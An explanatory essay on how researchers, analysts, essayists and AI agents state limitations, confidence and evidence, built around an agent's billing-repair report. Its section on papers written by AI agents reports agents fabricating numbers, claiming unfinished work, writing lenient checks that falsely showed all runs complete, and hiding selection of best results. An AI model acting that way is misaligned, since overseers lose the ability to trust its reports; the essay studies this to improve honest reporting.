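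Stating a limitation often has no effect on the rest of the paper. In ter Riet's sample, 84% of the papers that acknowledged limitations did not temper their conclusions because of them. Only 5% of all the papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract, which is the part most people read. Papers with industry support stated fewer limitations and used fewer hedges, such as "may" and "possibly", even after the researchers controlled for study type, quality and journal. The opening line of an agent's report, such as "The date fault in the billing service is fixed", works like an abstract, and a developer who reads only that line will miss any limitation stated further down.

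### Why mandatory limitations become generic

The two leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, made limitations sections mandatory in 2022 and 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) used a language model to classify the contents of these sections in 16,067 papers. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the mandate, and by late 2025 all of them did. The median length settled at about 140 words, but the average number of kinds of limitation per section rose from under two in 2020 to about three in 2025, so each one received less explanation.

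Authors also tended to soften their admissions. Leaving aside cases where one limitation followed another, the statement after a limitation was a plan for future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% expected by chance. Claims of strong results came just before limitations more often than expected by chance, especially before admissions that the method had performed poorly. In 90 papers from 2025, the model found no actual limitation in the section. Some of these sections only proposed future work, such as extending the study to more languages, without admitting that the study had covered only a few. The researchers stress that the order of statements can't show what the authors intended.

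They also describe the contents as strikingly uniform, because only 32 of 1,160 combinations of research area and limitation differed significantly from the field average. This probably overstates the uniformity, since a strict correction for so many comparisons would hide many modest differences. Among the exceptions, papers on human-centred language processing mentioned societal and ethical risks almost six times as often as expected.

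The usual failure is a limitation so general that it could appear in almost any paper, such as "The sample was small, and further research is needed." Readers can't tell from it which conclusion to doubt or by how much. Worse, a list of trivial problems can mislead readers into assuming that there are no serious ones, as Discover's *Is it always good thing to know your limitations?* argues. Authors have a reason to be vague. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, suggest that many weigh complete honesty against the risk that they won't be able to publish.

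Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, recommend four elements for a useful limitation:

- what the weakness is
- what it implies for the result
- what other approach could have avoided it
- what the researchers did to reduce it

Generic limitations most obviously lack the second element. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) gives an example from a study that compares geographical areas. The generic version is that the study doesn't identify mechanisms at the level of individuals. The revised version is that data on areas can show that participation is concentrated in certain places, but not why any particular person takes part, so readers know which claim to rely on and which to set aside.

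The same work adds a stricter rule that if the missing evidence is necessary for the paper's central claim, authors must change the study or the claim, not just promise future research. This would have affected many of the papers in ter Riet's sample, where authors acknowledged a limitation but did not temper their conclusion.

### Plans made before the results

Researchers who try enough analyses will usually find something. Suppose a team tests 20 ideas, all of them false, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false success is

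1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

When a team runs several tests but reports only the successful one, its paper looks the same as one from a team that had a single idea and tested it. With preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data, so readers can tell which tests the team planned and which patterns it noticed afterwards. Those patterns may be real, but they need new data to confirm them.

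In a registered report, a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data, and agrees to publish whatever they find as long as they follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

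A little algebra shows why 96% is hard to believe. Let *h* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let *w* be the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. If false hypotheses succeed 5% of the time, the expected share of positive results is

*hw* + 0.05(1 − *h*)

Researchers commonly aim for a *w* of 80%, so even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of results would be positive. With the same *w*, 44% positive results would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is much more plausible for research on open questions.

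Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that the registered format reduced selective publication and false positives. The gap may also arise because researchers choose the format for riskier hypotheses or to recheck doubtful findings. In 2019 Schäfer and Schwarz found a smaller difference, with 64% positive results in preregistered psychology papers, including registered reports, and 79% in others. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, and preregistration without advance review may achieve less.

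The billing agent noticed the 7 p.m. pattern in a log, so the same log can't independently test the diagnosis. But if the agent had read only the January log, it could, before opening the April log, predict in writing that the wrong dates will start at 8 p.m. after the March clock change. The execution record would show that the prediction came first, which human researchers have to establish by depositing their plan with a registry.

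### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

Doctors who write treatment guidelines rarely rely on a single study. Many use GRADE, a system for rating all the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard manual for reviewers of medical research, describes it in a chapter by Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. Reviewers give each outcome its own rating, so the evidence that a drug relieves pain may rate higher than the evidence that it is safe. They proceed as follows:

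1. Start at high if the evidence comes from randomised trials, and at low if it comes from studies without random assignment.
2. Consider five reasons for lowering the rating: flaws in how the researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), results that conflict (inconsistency), patients or treatments that differ from those in the question (indirectness), too little data for a precise estimate (imprecision), and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished (publication bias).
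3. Subtract one level for each serious concern and two for each very serious one. Minor concerns under several headings can add up to one level.
4. Consider raising the rating, mainly for studies without random assignment, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.
5. Stop at very low, which is the lowest rating.

Suppose five randomised trials suggest that a new painkiller works. The certainty rating starts at high. The patients knew which pill they had received and rated their own pain, so the reviewers subtract a level for risk of bias. They subtract another level for imprecision because the combined estimate is compatible with anything from a large benefit to none, which leaves the rating at low.

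Reviewers publish their reasons alongside the rating, so a doctor who thinks the patients' knowledge made little difference can add that level back and treat the evidence as moderate. Readers of American intelligence reports usually can't adjust a confidence level this way, because agencies apply different criteria.

Reviewers using GRADE still have to judge what counts as serious. Versions of the system also differ on the starting rating. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a simplified version, starts all studies of treatments without random assignment at low. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), starts non-randomised trials at high and only observational studies at low. The same trial could therefore start two levels apart, and a reader who sees only "low" won't know which rule the reviewers applied.

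Of the five reasons, indirectness is especially relevant to agents. Tests that use only noon payments are indirect evidence about evening payments, and an agent could warn the developer of this with the label "observed, but indirect".

### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales to rate findings because they come from fields as different as physics and economics. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both scales.

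Authors first rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement in the scientific community as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a confidence level, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low. The guidance does not fix a level for every combination, so two teams could reasonably assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings.

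Authors give a likelihood only if they can put a number on the uncertainty. The scale has seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Directive 203, by contrast, caps "likely" at 80%.

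Because the IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, authors can rate findings to which they can't assign a probability, such as the causes of a decline in fisheries. But experts don't fully separate the two scales. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022). Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others did. The experts' confidence rose more with the evidence than with agreement, although the guidance relies on both. They also gave a likelihood term a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". This is a sensible way to read weak evidence, but it means the likelihood term no longer has the fixed meaning in the table.

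*Confident, likely, or both?* analyzes three special reports that the panel published in 2018 and 2019, along with interviews with authors. Confidence terms had become more common, and some authors were still unsure how the scales differed. The panel had not updated the guidance since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently.

Confidence levels can also add little information. *Medium confusion*, a Future Earth commentary on an earlier report, complains that "high confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". As with GRADE, the rating is more useful if readers can see its basis, such as "medium evidence, high agreement".

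### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write complete papers about them, including methods and limitations sections. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these papers describe the work accurately. The researchers gave nine agents 15 open problems from physics, chemistry and related fields, along with conditions that scientists helped write. One condition was that every number in a paper must match a log entry. A grading agent then compared the 135 papers with the agents' code and records.

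None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90, the description of the method was at least partly wrong because it did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

The failure rate depends on the grader. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers using a different model and setup, and twice as many passed. They also examined 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Someone reading only the paper would have little chance of noticing these errors.

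Agents also leave out choices that a methods section should contain. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes two automated research systems that sometimes invented a dataset, or used only part of the one they received, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, disclosing this only in passing or not at all. A dated plan would have exposed the selection, but agents often don't keep one. In Lee and colleagues' test, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation.

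Lee and colleagues then read the records of 64 attempts to see what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. One agent planned to test four methods under two settings but scheduled them under only one. It then wrote a program that checked for completeness against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. "All 214 tests pass" has the same weakness, because the total includes only tests that somebody wrote.

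In 34 of the 64 attempts, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but described the shortfall or settled for a poorer solution instead of fixing it. An accurate description of a shortfall belongs in a limitations section, but Lee and colleagues had set no time limit, so the agents could have kept trying. Rewarding agents for admitting limitations could encourage them to stop early and write a good limitations section instead of finishing the work.

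### The billing report with methods and limitations

Suppose that the agent read only the January log and, as before, could open only two of the five repositories. A report in the form of a short scientific paper might read:

> Methods: I changed the function `to_invoice_date` in the billing service (code version 4f2a91c, Python 3.13). All 214 tests passed in `pytest tests/` both before and after the change. They cover totals, tax and invoice dates, but every test payment is at noon. In the January log, all 63 wrong dates belong to payments made after 7 p.m. in New York. I ran `rg to_invoice_date` in the `billing` and `accounts` repositories and found no use outside the billing service. Limitations: The tests also passed before the repair, so they do not show that it works. I did not test a payment made after 7 p.m. I could not open the `refunds`, `ledger` and `reports` repositories. If code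 there calls the function, its dates will change too. Someone with access can run the same search. I did not time a month-end run, which may not finish overnight if the new code is slower. A timed run on a copy of last month's data would show whether it does.

The first command runs the tests and the second searches for the function's name, so a developer can repeat both in a few minutes. The version number matters because a colleague may have changed the code since. The most informative detail is that the tests also passed before the repair, which a reader would not learn from "All 214 tests pass".

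A generic version of the limitations might read, "Testing was limited, and further validation is recommended." That is true of almost every repair, and a developer reading it wouldn't know to search the refunds code before releasing this one. For the repositories and the month-end run, the longer version gives the gap, its consequence and a way to close it, which covers most of Ross and Bibler Zaidi's four elements.

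The untested evening payment shouldn't be in the limitations. The report's central claim is that the date fault is fixed, and the agent could quickly write a test for an 8 p.m. payment. If it can't run that test, it should change the opening line to "I changed the date conversion, but have not confirmed that this fixes the fault."

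## Epistemic-status notes at the head of an essay

Some online essayists open with a note that begins "Epistemic status:" and tells readers how sure the writer is or what work went into the piece. A paper's limitations section, by contrast, comes near the end, which many readers never reach. No editor requires these notes or sets their wording. The custom began with a blogger who wanted to keep old essays online without seeming to stand by all of them.

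### From belief tags to free text

The blogger muflax (2011) explains in *Epistemic State* that deleting a text after a change of mind seemed wasteful, but that readers might mistake an unmarked text for a current opinion. So muflax tagged each text to show whether its author still believed it (*Epistemic State* itself is tagged "believed"), believed only part of it or had never believed it.

In *About This Website*, Gwern Branwen, who writes long essays and revises them for years, credits muflax with the idea. Gwern kept muflax's tags for fiction, emotional writing and plain logs, but replaced the levels of belief with eight words: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. Gwern adapted these words from the Kesselman List of Estimative Words, which has its roots in intelligence analysis. The chosen word expresses how likely the essay's overall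 ideas are to be right.

Gwern lists the words without percentages, so readers have to guess the numbers, much as Kent's readers did. "Possible" is the most likely to mislead, because Gwern uses it for the middle of the scale and people often take it to mean lower odds. Other tags on the site show how finished an essay is and, from 0 to 10, how important its topic is, so a reader can tell a polished essay on an unlikely claim from rough notes on a nearly certain one.

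Rice had adopted Gwern's scale in *Belief* by 2015. According to quanticle, a commenter on Raemon's *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (2018), Scott Alexander, who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex, replaced the fixed words with free text and used the notes mostly as disclaimers on very speculative posts. Appleton's *Epistemic Disclosure* quotes some of Alexander's notes, from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original".

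By the end of 2016 the notes were common on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, where *Epistemic Effort* welcomed their "critical mass of adoption". Bloggers elsewhere copied them. In *Epistemic Status*, Krycho announces the use of such notes, credits LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, and labels the announcement "extremely confident".

### What the notes report

Free text lets authors report much more than a degree of belief. The example below with a percentage comes from the head of *Epistemic Effort*. The others come from *Epistemic status*, a 2022 explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members discuss how to do the most good.

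| Extract from a note | What it reports |
|---|---|
| ">80% confident this is worth trying" | Confidence |
| "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship" | A possible bias |
| "I spent only around 5 hours on the work test" | Effort |
| "I ran this by a few people, who all agreed" | A check |
| "would welcome pushback and feedback" | The kind of discussion wanted |
| "Divine revelation" | Nothing; it is a joke |

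None of these kinds of information implies another. An author can spend 40 hours on a question and remain unsure, or be certain after five minutes. A request for criticism is not evidence about the claim, but it may make readers more willing to point out a mistake. *Epistemic status* also suggests that authors name the evidence that persuaded them, if it differs from the evidence they present. An author may cite many statistics but have been persuaded by one conversation with a professional, in which case rebutting the statistics will not change the author's mind.

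Most of the explainer's examples express a lot of doubt, but the explainer also encourages authors who are sure of something to say so. Expressing doubt is the safe choice for an essayist, as "moderate confidence" is for an intelligence analyst.

### Raemon's epistemic effort

Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, proposed in *Epistemic Effort* that authors report the steps they took to make sure they were right, instead of how confident they felt. The suggested steps range from idle musing and five minutes of serious thought by a timer to talking with people whose judgment the author respects, building a model that makes predictions, reviewing the literature and running a randomised trial. The proposal's own header lists five minutes of serious thought, a little thought about how to test the idea, and 45 minutes of writing.

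The scale was partly meant to change how people work. Raemon reasoned that authors would try harder if they could see an easy first step, a slightly harder next one and other people taking both. Raemon had planned to write only two paragraphs, but then followed the post's own advice and spent five minutes thinking of ways the scheme could fail. One was that an author might try something on a couple of people and call it a randomised trial.

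One commenter objected that five minutes' thought about economics from Robin Hanson, an economist, is probably worth more than five hours of research by an average undergraduate. Raemon replied that a confidence note is no better, because Hanson and the undergraduate can both write "pretty confident". With an effort note, a reader who knows Hanson's work can at least judge what five minutes of his thought is worth.

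Another commenter objected that the scale mixes effort with testing. An author can speculate for weeks without consulting any evidence, while a simple test may take minutes. Raemon called this a fair point, but replied that the scale was meant to move quickly from easy steps to empirical tests, and edited the post to make that clearer. In the billing example, an agent could likewise read 200 files and learn less about its repair than from one test payment at 8 p.m. In its effort note, the agent should first state what test it ran, or that it ran none, and then mention the files.

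### Klein's suspicion

Ezra Klein, a journalist, doubts that the notes make readers more careful. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described an essay that opens with a note giving 60% confidence, followed by 5,000 words of aggressive argument. A reader might treat the argument with caution, but might also decide that such a self-critical author deserves complete trust. He thinks invented percentages have a similar effect. To many readers, he says, "1 in 30" looks more convincing than "a low but real chance", even when the author has no data.

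No study appears to have measured how epistemic-status notes affect readers, and the nearest evidence concerns other labels. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested AI disclaimers on paragraphs of advice and collected 378 responses. Average trust was 3.94 on a five-point scale, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. This suggests that a disclaimer may do little to make readers more cautious. It does not show that a modest note raises trust, as Klein suspects, because trust would also stay high if readers ignored the disclaimers.

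The evidence on percentages is mixed. Readers in the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 survey found them convincing, as Klein would expect, but percentages tended to make people more cautious in the experiments by Friedman and colleagues. Neither study tested a single rating above a long argument. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same essay with a modest note, a confident note or no note, then asking how much readers believed its main claims.

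Devon Zuegel's experience, described in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), fits Klein's view. She found it "hilarious" that her notes had received a lot of praise, because she had started using them to publish half-baked ideas. The praise shows that readers can count a note in the author's favour, though not that they believe the essay below it.

### Unfinished thoughts and comparable labels

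Zuegel still defends the notes. She had written a well-researched piece arguing that totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state, but kept it in a folder for years because she could argue the opposite just as well. She could share the idea freely in conversation, where she could explain her doubts, and she realised that a note would let her do the same in print. Rice agrees that even poor articles sometimes contain a valuable insight, so readers gain if a note persuades a hesitant author to publish. An agent doesn't need this encouragement, because it has to send a report whatever state its work is in.

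Both defences concern the author's freedom to publish, but readers also have trouble comparing one author's notes with another's. Someone choosing between two essays can't rank "casual" against "political, opinionated, personal". In the discussion of Raemon's 2018 proposal, quanticle wrote that authors had come to use the notes to show off their wit, and that the notes were mostly not worth reading. Adam Zerner replied that readers can work out that "casual" implies little research and no great confidence. Said Achmiz answered that this takes a lot of shared background, which even a reader who had followed the community since before LessWrong existed often lacked.

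Raemon proposed giving authors a short menu of labels, probably "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative", with room for a comment. Vladimir Nesov disliked having to pick from options that were all slightly wrong. Quanticle accepted that authors would lose nuance, but thought readers would gain because software could then sort and filter the posts. Raemon had not yet checked whether the three labels fitted a sample of existing posts when asked about it.

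A menu would suit agents better than essayists in one respect, because a company may receive thousands of agent reports and want a program to sort them. But it would not make the agent's choice accurate, since an agent could mark every report "my best guess" and still meet the form's requirements.

### Doubt beside the claim it concerns

Gordon Seidoh Worley, also commenting on the 2018 proposal, objected that authors should learn to express doubt in the text instead of in a note at the top. Raemon replied that some authors think less clearly when they have to sound modest in every sentence, and that a note lets them write plainly. Gwern also asks for "unhedged" prose, with estimative words for probabilities, in a 2026 style guide intended mainly for language models.

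But a reader may forget the note by the tenth paragraph, or never see it if they read only a quotation from the essay. *Epistemic status* warns that a note can make authors wrongly confident that they have qualified their claims enough. It advises them to repeat serious doubts in the text and to give long posts a separate note for each section.

Luke Muehlhauser goes further in a 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The guide explains what the organisation calls reasoning transparency, which means writing so that readers can tell how much an analysis should change their minds. He advises authors to open with a summary that links to the details, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

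The guide lists 17 kinds of support that an author may have, alone or in combination. They include careful study of research the author is qualified to judge, a quick skim of research the author is not qualified to judge, an intuition, and a source the author can no longer remember. Several of Muehlhauser's examples would look odd in a journal. One sentence on a method of measuring sleep begins "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". Another passage gives cost estimates with a note that they come from vague memories of conversations. In a report on consciousness, he tells readers that he held its four main assumptions before he began, so that they don't mistake the assumptions for findings.

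Muehlhauser describes a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell that has 125 endnotes and gives a source or other indication of support for nearly every substantive claim. He says this much detail probably takes most analysts more time than it is worth. He would save the effort for the most important claims and use a few words for the rest. In the billing report, claim 3 would need only "The manual gives the timestamps as UTC; I haven't compared it with a real payment."

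### A header for the billing report

An agent that borrowed both of LessWrong's conventions might put this above its five claims:

> Epistemic status: fairly confident (85%).
>
> Epistemic effort: I ran all 214 tests, read the January log and the payment provider's page on timestamps, and searched two of the five repositories. I did not time a month-end run.

The 85% could come from very different beliefs. Suppose the agent gives 100% to the test result, 90% to the diagnosis, 95% to the timestamps, 60% to the absence of other callers and, as a pure guess, 80% to month-end speed. The average is 85%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

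1 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 41%

A developer would be badly mistaken to take the header to mean that the whole report is probably right. The header would still read 85% if the agent gave every claim 85%, so the developer can't use it to find the incomplete search. Lowering it to 60%, to match the weakest of the five claims, would cast doubt on a test run that the developer can look up. No single figure fits both that test run and a slowdown that the agent never measured.

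The effort line is more useful, and the developer can compare most of it with the execution record.

| Statement in the header | What to look for in the record |
|---|---|
| Fairly confident (85%) | Nothing corresponds to it |
| Ran all 214 tests | The test command and its output |
| Read the log and the provider's page | The calls that opened them, and the text they returned |
| Searched two of the five repositories | The search commands and the folders they covered |
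| Did not time a month-end run | No such run anywhere in a complete record |

The developer can check the effort line today from a single report, because the software logs each test when it runs. The log can't show whether the agent was right to be 85% sure that a repair would work. The outcome can't settle that either, since a repair with an 85% chance of success can still fail, so testing such figures takes many reports.

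Essayists' readers rarely have this advantage, and must take "40 hours" on trust or rely on the author's reputation. But an agent's record can confirm only the steps that leave a trace. It can show that the agent opened the January log, but not that it interpreted the log correctly, and "thought seriously for five minutes" would be as hard to verify for an agent as for a person. A logged step may also have been done badly. If the agent misspelt the function's name, the record would still show that it had searched two repositories and found nothing.

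## What keeps human labels honest, and what an AI agent lacks

An essayist who writes "I spent 40 hours on this" may have spent four. Few readers could prove it, but if an author is caught once, readers may not believe the next note. Such social enforcement, meaning the penalties other people impose for mislabelling, also supports evidentials, intelligence standards and scientific papers. It is strong in some of these practices and surprisingly weak in others, so the difference between people and agents is not simply that people face penalties and agents don't.

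### Detection, connection and cost

Social enforcement has three parts. Someone has to detect that a label is wrong. They have to remember who used it when deciding whether to trust that speaker's later claims. And the speaker has to lose something they care about as a result of the discovery, such as a job, a publication or the respect of neighbours.

Let *d* be the chance that someone detects a false label, *r* the chance that they then connect it with the speaker, and *c* the cost to the speaker if they do. The expected penalty is

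*d* × *r* × *c*

A speaker who cares only about the outcome will mislabel whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose an analyst could save an hour by calling a source reliable without checking it. A reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing and a 90% chance of remembering who wrote the report, and the analyst would find the lost standing as bad as 50 hours of extra work. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5 hours, so the shortcut isn't worth taking. For an anonymous commenter whom readers have only a 2% chance of recognising again, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes, which is less than the hour saved.

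The figures are invented, and few people calculate like this. But the three parts multiply, so if any of them is zero, the penalty is zero. For example, a speaker with nothing to lose faces no penalty for a false label, even if every reader notices it.

### Speakers who question a marker

Listeners can question an evidential, a marker of how the speaker knows something, separately from the rest of the sentence. Aikhenvald shows this with an exchange in Wanka Quechua, a language of Peru, taken from work by Rick Floyd. One speaker tells another, "They say you entered my house", using the ending for reported information. The other answers, "WHO says that?!", which challenges the source without addressing whether the accusation is true. The first speaker replies that lots of people saw it, now using the ending for direct evidence.

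Speakers of such languages are generally ready to explain why they chose a marker, and they correct a wrong one by restating it with a verb such as "see" or "hear". According to Aikhenvald, linguists have not documented the same habit for markers of certainty. She suggests that certainty is a personal matter, and that others avoid questioning it to save face. If so, a label that gives the basis for a claim is easier to challenge than one that gives the speaker's confidence. A listener has more to ask about "I saw it", such as where the speaker was standing, than about "I'm fairly sure".

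Mislabelling can have social consequences. Tariana speakers state their sources precisely, even in Portuguese, partly so that nobody accuses them of incompetence or sorcery. The visual marker also covers what people see through supernatural powers, which may be why choosing a marker carelessly can raise suspicions of sorcery. The linguist Martha Hardman and her colleagues felt a milder pressure among speakers of the Jaqi languages, which include Aymara. They had to adjust their English to always say how they knew things, to avoid upsetting their Jaqi-speaking friends.

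In a small community, it is easy to connect a wrong marker to the person who used it, because that person will still be there tomorrow. Detecting a wrong marker depends on what the listener knows. If nobody else was near the river, nobody can tell whether the speaker saw the boat arrive or only heard about it. Linguists' fieldwork shows that these penalties exist, but not how often speakers use the wrong marker or get caught.

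### Reviewers, referees and readers

Intelligence agencies use routine reviews to look for mislabeled judgments. Under Directive 203, each agency must evaluate its own reports against the standards and report to ODNI every year. ODNI also runs a wider review, reports the findings to Congress and uses them to improve training. ODNI says it evaluates hundreds of finished reports from all the agencies and interviews senior readers. The directive sets no penalty for an individual analyst who mislabels a judgment. Any personal consequences have to come through supervisors, who know who wrote the draft even when its readers don't.

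The ombuds deals with pressure in the opposite direction, where an analyst may have labelled a judgment correctly and is then pressed to change it, for instance for political reasons. Analysts outside ODNI normally complain to their own agency first, but they can go to ODNI's ombuds if they doubt that the agency will keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds can start an inquiry, and also surveys analysts about whether the agencies are protecting objectivity. A subordinate agent has no such way to complain when its "low confidence" label disappears from the final report, unless someone builds one.

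Penalties can also make labels worse. An analyst who fears being wrong can stay vague or choose a safe middle grade. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments out of fear of being wrong.

In science, referees and editors read a paper before publication, and other laboratories may later try to repeat the work. Authors sign their papers, so a false claim is easy to trace to them, and rejection or a lost reputation matters to anyone who wants a career in research. Detecting a false claim is harder, because a referee sees the manuscript but not the laboratory, and a replication may take years or never happen.

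*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on an online forum, describes how readers hold essayists to their claims. Readers remember whether a writer's claims turn out true, perhaps separately for each subject, and they treat a claim differently if the writer introduced it as a guess. A writer who turns out to be wrong can admit the mistake but can't pretend afterwards that the claim was never serious. This works even if the writer uses an online pseudonym, as long as they keep it. But readers can only track claims they can check.

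### What misplaced confidence costs a speaker

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on whether people penalise witnesses for being too sure. In one, which the British Psychological Society summarises, a confident witness and an unconfident one gave evidence about a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The error was on a side issue, but it made the confident witness's account of the accident less credible too.

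*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) explains why such a penalty might exist. A confident speaker gives listeners a sort of guarantee by accepting a loss of reputation if the message is wrong. In three experiments, two advisers gave the same advice, one confidently and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but trusted the unconfident one more after learning that the advice was bad. One of these experiments and one other compared advisers whom participants had chosen for their confidence with advisers chosen for their competence. After bad advice, participants lost more trust in those chosen for confidence. People thus seem to penalise the broken guarantee as well as the error.

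They also take the speaker's evidence into account. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) imagine a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. In a second story, the witness identifies the right person, but camera footage shows that the witness could not have seen the passenger's face. In two experiments, they found that strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who was wrong, and that weak evidence damaged trust in a confident speaker who was right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had earlier concluded, from two experiments with opposing witnesses, that credibility depends on whether a source was justified. A label that states the basis for a claim needs this kind of penalty, because the label can be false even when the claim is true.

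In four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found speakers less credible when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but five- and six-year-olds did not.

Sometimes adults don't penalise overconfidence either. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found in three studies that overconfident people did not end up with lower status in a group than people who judged themselves accurately, even after the others had seen how they performed. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) attributes the conflicting findings to how people expressed their confidence. In five experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one and then learned how both had performed. Confident people who performed badly lost their advantage if they had put their confidence into words, but usually kept it if they had shown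 it only through their manner, such as tone of voice or posture.

The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability. A colleague who talks loudly in a meeting might be 60% sure or 95% sure, and can later deny having claimed to be certain. When the researchers clearly tied the confident manner to a claim that could prove false, speakers were penalized for it too.

An agent report without labels allows some of the same deniability, because it sounds sure throughout but doesn't include how the agent reached each claim. A developer who discovers that nobody timed the month-end run can complain that the prediction was wrong, but can't point to a false statement about its basis. If the report had labeled the prediction "measured", the developer could point to that label. Explicit labels are therefore useful even before anyone enforces them, because they give readers a specific statement about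 the evidence that can be shown to be false.

In most of these experiments, the researchers revealed the error and made clear who was responsible for it. The results therefore show that people often penalize an error once they know about it and who made it, but not how often people learn either of these things in ordinary life.

### Can an AI system assert anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be held to its words. Much of the debate concerns assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give several reasons to think that chatbots can assert: part of their function is to provide accurate information, they can switch between reporting, asking and storytelling, and when challenged they defend, explain or retract their claims, as people do.

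Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. The system's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and those who interact with it must be able to sanction it. They think that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the requirement about function but fail the one about sanctions. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, sanctions need three conditions:

- others keep track of the speaker's credibility
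- the speaker is sensitive to this tracking
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker

People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and human ratings shape its behaviour during training, so some chatbots may meet the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn deny that current systems meet the last one. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it would be odd to say that anyone had sanctioned it, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. To have interests, they suggest, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something. Agents have become far more capable since the journal accepted the paper in April 2024, but skill at a task doesn't by itself give a system interests.

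Another answer is that the agent speaks for someone else. In 2013 Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. Her father is responsible for the request even though she makes it. Nickel argued that people or companies are ultimately responsible for a machine's words, or that nobody is.

On this view, it is hard to say who the father is in the billing example. The company that trained the model never saw the report. The developer who started the agent is the report's reader, and can hardly vouch to themselves that the tests pass. The comparison works better when the developer forwards the report to a manager, because the developer then vouches for it.

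Butlin and Viebahn also point out that a messenger who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion. A spokesperson who chooses the words makes claims about what the employer thinks, and people can sanction the spokesperson for getting those wrong. An agent that writes its own report is more like the spokesperson, so it again matters whether anyone can sanction it.

Other philosophers treat machine output as something short of full assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that resembles testimony and meets a similar standard of accuracy. The term covers loudspeaker announcements and the dates that cameras print on photographs. Fintan Mallory treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop. Williams and Bayne object that neither account captures how an advanced chatbot differs from a much simpler machine.

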